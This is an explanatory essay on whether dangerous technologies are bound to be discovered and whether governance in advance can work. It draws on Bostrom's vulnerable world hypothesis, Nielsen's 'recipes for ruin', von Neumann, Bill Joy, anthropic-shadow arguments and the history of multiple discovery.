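# Are dangerous technologies bound to be discovered, and can the world govern them in advance?

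## What is the disagreement about?

People have long disagreed about whether a society can prevent a dangerous technology from being developed. Some hold that anything nature permits will eventually be discovered, so trying to prevent it is futile. Others point to technologies that governments and scientists steered, delayed or dropped. A third group expects the discovery and wants controls in place before it happens. The debate developed around nuclear weapons, had expanded to biotechnology and nanotechnology by 2000, and today mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI). It involves two questions, whether discovery is inevitable and whether governance in advance can work, and much of the confusion comes from people treating an answer to one as an answer to both.

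People who think a dangerous technology is bound to be discovered often say "it will happen anyway". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this view at length in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay closes with a job advertisement, so they have a stake in the claim. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that physical limits and economic incentives determine what comes next. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where putting up barriers will "only delay the inevitable". They are mainly concerned with the automation of human labour, which they welcome, but they mean the argument to cover weapons too and use the atomic bomb as their test case.

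Said of a technology that could wreck a civilization, "it will happen anyway" contains four claims: that such a technology is possible, that someone will find it, that someone will build and use it, and that nothing anyone does beforehand changes the outcome. These come apart. Human cloning became feasible about a generation ago, on Barnett and colleagues' own account, and nobody has developed it. (They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, which makes it a weak test.)

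Even the possibility of a catastrophic technology depends on more than physics. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and simple procedure by which an individual or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether a procedure counts as one depends partly on what defences already exist. A pathogen that would devastate one population does little to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less of a threat where an effective shield is already in place. Preparation can therefore sometimes prevent a technology from being catastrophic. Nielsen adds that some recipes may defeat every defence, in which case only avoiding the research would help.

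### From discovery to spread

"Happen" also covers several different events. Discovery is when someone learns that something is feasible and roughly how to do it. Development turns that knowledge into a working device or procedure. Deployment puts it to use, and spread is when more people get it or learn how to make it.

Efforts to control nuclear weapons failed to prevent their discovery and development, but later largely limited their spread. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recounted in Wired (2000) how the American project, which drew its urgency from the fear that Hitler might get the bomb, continued after Germany surrendered. The United Nations received the Baruch Plan for international control in 1946 but never adopted it, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, reports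 in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

Barnett and colleagues look at the same history and see failure, because many countries did build and stockpile the bomb. Both readings are fair because they concern different stages. The second stage, limiting how many hold a weapon, helps when the danger grows with the number of holders, but does little when one holder is enough to cause the harm. The nuclear record may also make other technologies look easier to control than they are, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that somebody has to mine and refine, whereas anyone can copy an idea, as Joy pointed out.

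### Fatalism, determinism and forecasts

Philosophers since antiquity have called "it will happen anyway" reasoning the idle argument. It holds, for example, that a sick man need not call a doctor, because he is already fated either to recover or not to. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) gives the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's reply, which rejects this conclusion without denying fate. Precautions may be what saves you, and if so, you were fated to take them.

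According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002), people ordinarily use "fatalism" to mean resignation to an event they think inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records another sense, that human choice and action have no influence on the future, and finds it barely coherent on its face. This last view is hard to take seriously as a claim about all events.

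Fatalism about discovery is the narrower belief that somebody will find a dangerous technology whatever anyone does, so effort to prevent it is wasted. This belief is coherent. If twenty laboratories are after the same result, any one of them can stop and the result will still be found. The argument usually goes wrong when it concludes from this that nothing can make a difference, because a rule binding all twenty laboratories might.

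Determinism is the view that outcomes have causes, and effort is one of them. The abstract of Machan's *Is Agent Causality Spooky?* contrasts this with fatalism, which it calls "determinism with you left out." The Blog of the APA instead distinguishes the two on the ground that fatalism makes no reference to causation. On either account, a determinist can expect a treaty to work, because treaties are also causes. Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic or under competitive pressure, with little room for choice. If these claims are right, treaties and other efforts have less influence over technology, but they still have some.

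Barnett and colleagues mix determinism with fatalism. Their appeal to physical constraints and incentives is determinist, but their statement that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now" is fatalist. Later they allow that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, which a thorough fatalist could not grant. Drago objects in a reply, *Technocalvinism*, that their doctrine goes well beyond technological determinism and leaves people blameless for what they build. Drago adds that anyone who believed a cause to be inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This is not quite right, since Barnett and colleagues recruit in order to bring the date forward. But if people can do that, they can presumably also delay it.

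A forecast is a weaker claim than either doctrine. It gives the likelihood of an event, often with a date, and leaves open what could change that likelihood. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, relies on a forecasting tournament's estimates of the probability that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10.25 percent among subject experts and 4 percent among "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Nielsen gives no number but thinks recipes for ruin are likely to be found one day if discovery continues under existing institutions. He takes this as a reason to ask which institutions could avert that outcome.

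A forecast that comes true does not show that the event had to happen. A chapter on *Fatalism* on the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano's site explains why, using Aristotle's example of a sea battle. It is necessarily true that if there will be a sea battle tomorrow, there will be one, but it does not follow that the battle itself is necessary.

People who hear predictions about technology may also act on them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that trends everyone thinks are inescapable will probably become so, because people who might have objected stay out of the argument. The column also says that historians and sociologists find the idea of technological necessity laughable, but that dismissal is too quick. Kevin Kelly defends a version of that idea in *Progression of the Inevitable*, though he concedes that a convincing proof would require running history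 again.

### Forms of governance in advance

Pre-emptive governance covers the rules, institutions and means of enforcement that people set up before a technology exists or is in use. The mildest form is foresight, in which someone studies where a line of research leads and warns the people who make decisions about it.

Funding is a stronger tool for steering technology. Clancy imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up science and so enable individuals to engineer powerful bioweapons sooner. Funders can also back protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technology development. Drago's example is renewable energy, which depended on subsidies for years before it could compete with coal. Maas observes that early investment in one kind of hardware can lock a field into one path for decades, so redirecting that investment is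 another way to steer it.

Rules on conduct require more agreement. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. A moratorium pauses a line of research or a use of a technology, often until some condition is met. A treaty, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, binds states.

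A treaty may be backed by inspection, which lets each party check that the others comply, and by enforcement against those that do not. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked after the Second World War, went further and proposed that nations hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. A funding rule can affect discovery itself, but inspection can begin only once there is a laboratory, a stockpile or a test to inspect.

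Governing dangerous technologies in advance is tractable if we can expect added effort to make a real difference, even if it is small. A measure that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 might be worth a great deal of money, even though most of the danger would remain. Governance can also make a difference without preventing a technology altogether, by delaying it, limiting how many actors have it, or ensuring that a defence comes first.

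*Are technologies inevitable* connects the two halves of the dispute by linking inevitability to how well policy can steer innovation. Policy has more influence over the end point where early choices strongly shape it, and much less where every path leads to the same result. Even then, policy can still affect how quickly technologies arrive and in what order.

### The dispute since 1955

In 1955 the magazine *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to picture the next 25 years for a series called "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, most contributors were as optimistic as the title. The exception was the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), who had helped build the American nuclear arsenal and by then sat on the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, he argued that since the eighteenth century industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology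 by spreading over more territory and forming larger political units, but that the effects of technology now reached across the whole earth and there was no more room to expand.

Von Neumann then ruled out banning particular dangerous technologies as a remedy. He argued that the parts of science are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy can keep them apart for only perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last longer. Because the harmful techniques can bring military advantage, there would be an incentive to break a ban, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. Any authority able to do that would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems. A ban also went against the whole ethos of the industrial age, which he thought only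 disasters on the feared scale could change.

He was still not resigned. He wrote that once possibilities such as climate control become real, people will exploit them, and that it will "therefore" be necessary to develop new political forms. He declined to say which forms, and trusted in a long series of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann expected people to intervene deliberately in the climate within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine, but seventy years later nothing of that size exists. He also argued that trying to separate useful technologies from harmful ones was futile because any success would last only about half a decade. Clancy replies that a head start of several years for protective technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

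Joy accepted much of the diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion about bans. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because people might be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He rejected escape into space as a solution, and also defensive shields, which he thought would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was based on the view that such weapons took great effort to create but could then be copied easily.

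Joy thought verification would be difficult but not impossible, and harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Von Neumann had treated that resemblance as an almost insurmountable obstacle, but Joy thought it could be overcome by giving up privacy and commercial secrecy. The precedent he chose, the Biological Weapons Convention, is weaker than he made it sound because it has no inspectorate. Critics responded within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

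The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two questions in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He conjectured that continued research will eventually produce every important basic capability that is possible. He proposed that at some point this will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governance becomes far stronger.

### Four positions

The dispute involves two yes-or-no questions, so there are four possible positions. Barnett and colleagues hold that dangerous technologies will be discovered and that efforts to prevent their development will fail, at least where a technology promises quick and overwhelming advantages. Bostrom also expects discovery as long as research continues, but he treats this as the reason for stronger institutions, and Nielsen holds a similar view. Joy thought that the dangerous technologies could be avoided and that relinquishing them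 could be enforced. Maas leans the same way, but more cautiously. He finds the historical record of restraint better than rational self-interest would predict, but warns that AI lacks several of the features that made restraint easier in the past.

The remaining position, that discovery is avoidable but deliberate governance is hopeless, is hard to attribute to anyone, though it is not absurd. In one of Maas's cases, England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The accident shows that a feasible technology can fail to appear, but it offers little help to anyone who wants to repeat the effect on purpose.

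Bostrom's disagreement with Barnett and colleagues matters most, because both sides expect the discovery. Let *p* be the chance that the discovery comes, *H* the harm it would do in an unprepared world, *r* the share of that harm that preparation would prevent, and *c* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. "It will happen anyway" is a claim about *p*, and raising *p* to 1 strengthens the case for preparing. To conclude that preparation is useless, a fatalist has to show that *r* is close to zero, which takes a separate argument.

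The advantage that draws many rivals towards a discovery also rewards whichever of them later breaks the rules, so the technologies with the highest *p* may also have the lowest *r*. Von Neumann supplied the core of this argument.

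## Are there catastrophic technologies waiting to be found?

Whether an undiscovered catastrophic technology is possible depends largely on physics, chemistry and biology that people do not yet know. The debate therefore relies heavily on thought experiments and on arguments about what humanity's survival so far proves.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to pulling balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

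### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example changes one fact in the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only an electric current, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

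Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the idea further. If he had convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, it could not have explained the ban without creating an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Expelled students would have guessed at the reason, some of them correctly, and physicists abroad would have found the method themselves.

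In the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, with constant surveillance and execution on the spot for anyone who kept them. In the pessimistic scenario, order would have broken down and the bombing would have ended only when nobody could build a bomb any more. Even then, the survivors' descendants would have faced the same danger once they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

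The example is less far-fetched than it sounds. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. One modern American bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kilotonne. The energy is cheap, and what protects us is that the material is hard to get. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it, but even that crude bomb needed plutonium.

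### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
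- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- There are a great many actors with a wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures, and people might accept such measures to prevent catastrophes far smaller than extinction.

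Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional on the present order persisting, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. The ways out he proposes are much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. A vulnerability can also close if an affordable defence appears. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

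### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would cause the devastation and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as his "easy nukes" example, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, is enough to cause disaster. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each use does. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build a single bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after one release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

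If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and they would not need to coordinate. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many deaths a future technology would let one person cause.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a technology gives powerful actors with ordinary motives an incentive to do something devastating. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly with missile submarines that strategists believed were practically impossible to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed. Each side's fear that the other would strike first could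 then have started a war that neither wanted.

In Type-2b cases, a great many people each do a little damage, and together they devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that the emissions expected to warm the Earth by about 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory could cause the devastation, but all of them would have ordinary reasons to keep burning fuel. He thinks half the world's population might take an action like this for a private gain of less than 1 percent of annual income.

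Bostrom's Type-0 category covers accidents that would happen even if everyone were well-meaning and well coordinated. In his "surprising strangelets" case, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists calculate that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. The Manhattan Project had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

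Researchers also disagree about how small a risk is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes physicists who assessed a particle collider for calling a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that it would destroy the Earth "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, that risk comes to 600,000 expected deaths.

### The friendly world and the planet of magnesium sand

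Nielsen's recipes for ruin, which are cheap and simple procedures for catastrophe, overlap most with Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life. He thinks it was a sensible default when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the science of the past hundred years gives serious reason to doubt it.

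Nielsen did not word his hypothesis as the strict negation of Bostrom's, and he regards the two as ends of a continuum. Both could be true. A technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity, but left the rest able to rebuild, would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold and still friendly by Nielsen's. People who argue about whether the world is vulnerable may therefore be disagreeing about how much damage counts.

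Nielsen describes a hypothetical planet to show how a danger could stay hidden. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, with a thin layer of inert magnesium oxide covering each grain. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen. Somebody who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and the fire would sustain itself and spread across the planet.

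The inhabitants would find this absurd until they learned the relevant chemistry, and then they could easily start the fire. Until then, their ignorance would be their main protection. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry and hasn't worked out in detail whether such a planet is possible. It would presumably also have to be free of lightning, or the sand would have burned long before anyone lived there.

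Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, predicted that it would never go off, saying he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen points out that bringing two inert lumps of material together quickly is not an obvious way to destroy a city unless you already know about chain reactions.

### What does survival so far prove?

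People on the magnesium planet might have drawn a thousand balls without harm and concluded that invention is safe. We can use a simple model to estimate how strongly such a record supports that conclusion. Suppose an unknown share *θ* of the balls is black, each draw is independent, and, before any draws, every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

For a given *θ*, the chance of *n* harmless draws in a row is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *θ*, that is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* harmless draws is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* draws are harmless, given that the first *n* were:

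(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After *n* harmless draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1 percent when *n* is 1,000. Although each draw looks safe, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is 1 − 1001/2001, or about 50 percent.

This depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the urn contains no black balls, so it implies that disaster is certain if we keep drawing forever. Suppose we start instead with a 1 percent chance that there are none, and spread the other 99 percent evenly as before. After 1,000 harmless draws, the chance that there are none rises to about 91 percent, and the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 4.5 percent, compared with about 50 percent under the uniform prior. If we start with a 50 percent chance that there are none, the chance of a black ball in the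 next 1,000 draws is about 0.05 percent.

Some researchers think survivors should trust their track record even less, because nobody would be left to record a discovery that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented us from being here.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, occurred in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humans would survive it. Among histories with survivors, the share that include the catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, this is about 9 percent. Survivors who took that figure for the real risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.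 If *Q* is zero, no survivor finds such a catastrophe in the past, however likely it was.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors also know that they have lasted a long time, which is more likely if fatal events are rare. In his model the two effects cancel out, and over a long enough record the observed frequency of eruptions is a good guide to the true rate. He thinks 1,000 generations without a fatal eruption suggest that such eruptions are unlikely, just as 1,000 tails in a row suggest that a coin is unlikely to land heads. He also argues that a Martian who is in no danger and studies the Earth's record from outside should trust the observed frequency, and that people on Earth should too.

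Others have tried to estimate the risk of catastrophe without using our survival as evidence. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom derive a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes from when planets form. If such catastrophes were frequent, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early. This method helps with natural disasters, but we have no comparable sample of civilizations from which to estimate the risk from inventions.

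Thomas's reply looks right for the urn, since the calculation above already treats 1,000 harmless draws as evidence that black balls are rare. But philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can count as evidence in this way.

Near misses should be more informative, because people survive to count them, but experts also disagree about what they show. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely than not. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability of such a war had always been very low.

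### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

The calculation also assumes that future draws resemble past ones, which is doubtful. Nielsen discusses the argument that if a very easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by accident. People have applied this argument to ice-nine, a fictional form of water that would turn the oceans solid. He answers that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water deeply could concentrate on the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random. Dangerous weapons usually come from directed searches of this kind, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety as people learn more.

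Better understanding could also make invention safer. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. He argues that if people could see how technologies depend on one another, they could find the black balls in the urn and leave them there. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find a fault in a car without knowing every part in detail. The magnesium planet suggests a limit, since no map of technologies made before the relevant chemistry was known would have shown the danger.

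Bostrom accepts that the urn is too simple. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn should also be narrow, because some technologies have to come before others, and many people should be reaching into it rather than one careful person. The draws are then no longer independent, so the 50 percent figure cannot serve as a forecast.

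A technology's colour may also change with the defences against it. A black ball in one century could be a grey one in the next, or the reverse if defences decay.

### Has destruction become easier?

If small groups were steadily gaining the power to do great harm, the trend should appear in past data. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series with such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who examined an index of weapon lethality in 2018. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar,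 and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable to individuals, but much weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Data on chemical explosives would not have revealed the atomic bomb before 1945, and the record on the magnesium planet would be flat until the day of the fire. Measures based on spending can also mislead because, as a reader commented under the post, thieves do not pay to build the weapons they steal.

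Hanson also worries that policy based on very unlikely but extreme scenarios will go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. In other extreme scenarios, too much governance causes the disaster, and it may be very hard to weigh these against Bostrom's.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes the related problem of "Pascal's mugging", in which many tiny chances of enormous gains or losses overwhelm rational decision-making. It recommends that before acting on such a hypothesis, we put a lower bound on its probability and check whether other hypotheses deserve at least as much concern.

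Bostrom's best reply is that the chance of a black ball is not obviously tiny. Nobody has shown that it is small, and the urn calculation can give very different answers. He also says that he is only offering one reason for stronger governance, not weighing its drawbacks. The easy nukes thought experiment therefore cannot justify any particular policy by itself. It shows what would follow if such a technology existed, but not how likely that is.

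### Collapse without a black ball

Civilization might also become fragile through inventions that are individually harmless. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim replaces the urn with a robot searching a landscape for rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to a black ball, but it may also dig so carelessly that the ground gives way. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

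The underlying arithmetic is simple. If a system needs all *N* of its components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, then the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*)…(1 − *F_N*)

If a system needs all 100 of its components to work, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the system has a 63 percent chance of failing. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. Modern farms may depend on satellite positioning, specialized chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can hit many farms at once.

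The shared dependence is often hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Manheim argues that companies also have too little reason to fix such problems, because a firm's failure damages everyone who depends on it, while the firm can lose no more than its own existence. Moderate spending on reliability may make things worse, since rarer failures allow more complexity to build up before anyone notices the weakness. Better policing would not help, because nobody is trying to cause harm.

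Manheim's argument depends on several conditions. At least one critical system must keep trading resilience for efficiency, society must not become so rich that spare capacity is cheap, and some weaknesses must remain hard to find. For a general collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler technology, and failures must spread or happen at the same time. Manheim argues that computer networks, which keep working when parts fail, are not a counterexample, because engineers design them to withstand the faults they expect, which does not protect them against unexpected ones.

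Manheim's answer is reasonable, but the failures he cites were all limited. When Salesforce, a widely used service for managing customer contacts, went offline, companies in many industries stopped selling only briefly. The shortage of car paint did not come close to threatening civilization. The mechanism is also very close to Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each have an incentive to do a little damage. Manheim presents it as a fifth kind of vulnerability, though he notes the parallel with climate change. He does add a reason to worry about technologies that nobody would think to ban.

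### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen concedes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it is about all possible future technologies. Inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but nobody would be left to report the result, and it still would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable. Bostrom's hypothesis is just as hard to disprove. Manheim argues that even proving that no single technology is a black ball would not disprove it, because harmless inventions could still combine into a fragile system. Ćirković adds that the condition "technological development continues" is ambiguous, since development could continue in a more controlled form.

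The best answer to this objection is that the friendly view is no easier to test, and a society that pursues every line of research has in effect adopted it. Evidence can still make either view more or less plausible. Nielsen cites fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics as phenomena that people probably could not have predicted before encountering them or understanding the science. These examples suggest that nature may hold other surprises of the same kind, but they don't show how many there are or how destructive they would be.

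Even if catastrophic technologies are possible, people may never find them. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many ways to arrange matter and information for anyone to search. Bostrom expects that if a catastrophic technology is possible and research continues, someone will eventually discover it, but its being possible is not enough to guarantee that.

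## Is everything that can be invented bound to be invented?

Bostrom expects someone to find a catastrophic technology eventually, if one is possible, because he holds a more general view about invention, which he calls the technological completion conjecture (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

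The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or calculating quickly, and doesn't specify which devices provide them. Some paraphrases are much stronger. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, omits the words "important" and "basic", so it covers all technological capabilities that physics allows.

The condition requires only that research in general continues, not research on the particular capability. Bostrom allows that funding can bring some capabilities sooner. He thinks the neglected ones will arrive too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If he is right, abandoning one dangerous field only delays the discovery, and only a general halt to science would prevent it for good. Von Neumann said much the same in 1955.

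Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so even though research continues, for example because of a permanent ban. Even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before it has found everything, and humanity might never use a capability it obtains.

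### Too many possible machines

The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a machine has 100 parts and each can be any of ten types, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A civilization has limited time and matter, so it will never build most of these designs, including some fairly simple ones.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, accepts the arithmetic but calls the complaint uninteresting. He cares more about whether an advanced civilization could achieve any significant capability it needed or wanted. There are far fewer capabilities than designs, because many designs do the same job. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors all work as switches in a computer, so a civilization that missed one could use another. It may be enough for one person or a small group to want a capability, and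 Sandberg thinks that achieving technological ends has generally become easier for more people over time.

This reply works against the objection, but it also weakens the conjecture. Bostrom claims that people *will* obtain the important capabilities, whereas Sandberg defends the claim that they *could* if somebody wanted to. The difference matters for accidents. Nobody on Nielsen's magnesium planet wants to set fire to the sand or knows that it is possible, so they would discover the danger only if another interest, such as curiosity about chemistry, led them to it. Sandberg's reply best supports the conjecture for weapons and other technologies that promise somebody an advantage.

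Sandberg also gives examples of ideas that people built long after they were first imagined. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before there were helicopters. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. These examples are weak evidence, because Sandberg chose ideas that came true. The Babbage case is even evidence against inevitability. Sandberg notes that machinists of the time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, yet the machine went unbuilt for more than a century and a half, though people had long since found other ways to do its calculations.

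### What multiple discovery can show

Nobody can rerun history, so the closest we can get to testing whether an invention was inevitable is to look at multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs. The Psychologist describes the usual inference from such cases, which is that if either man had never been born, someone else would have invented the light bulb.

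In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases of independent invention or discovery by more than one person. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for examples from 1420 to 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

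The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Governments and funders cannot do much about accumulated knowledge, but they can influence what researchers pay attention to, so on Merton's account a discovery can be inevitable under one research policy and not under another.

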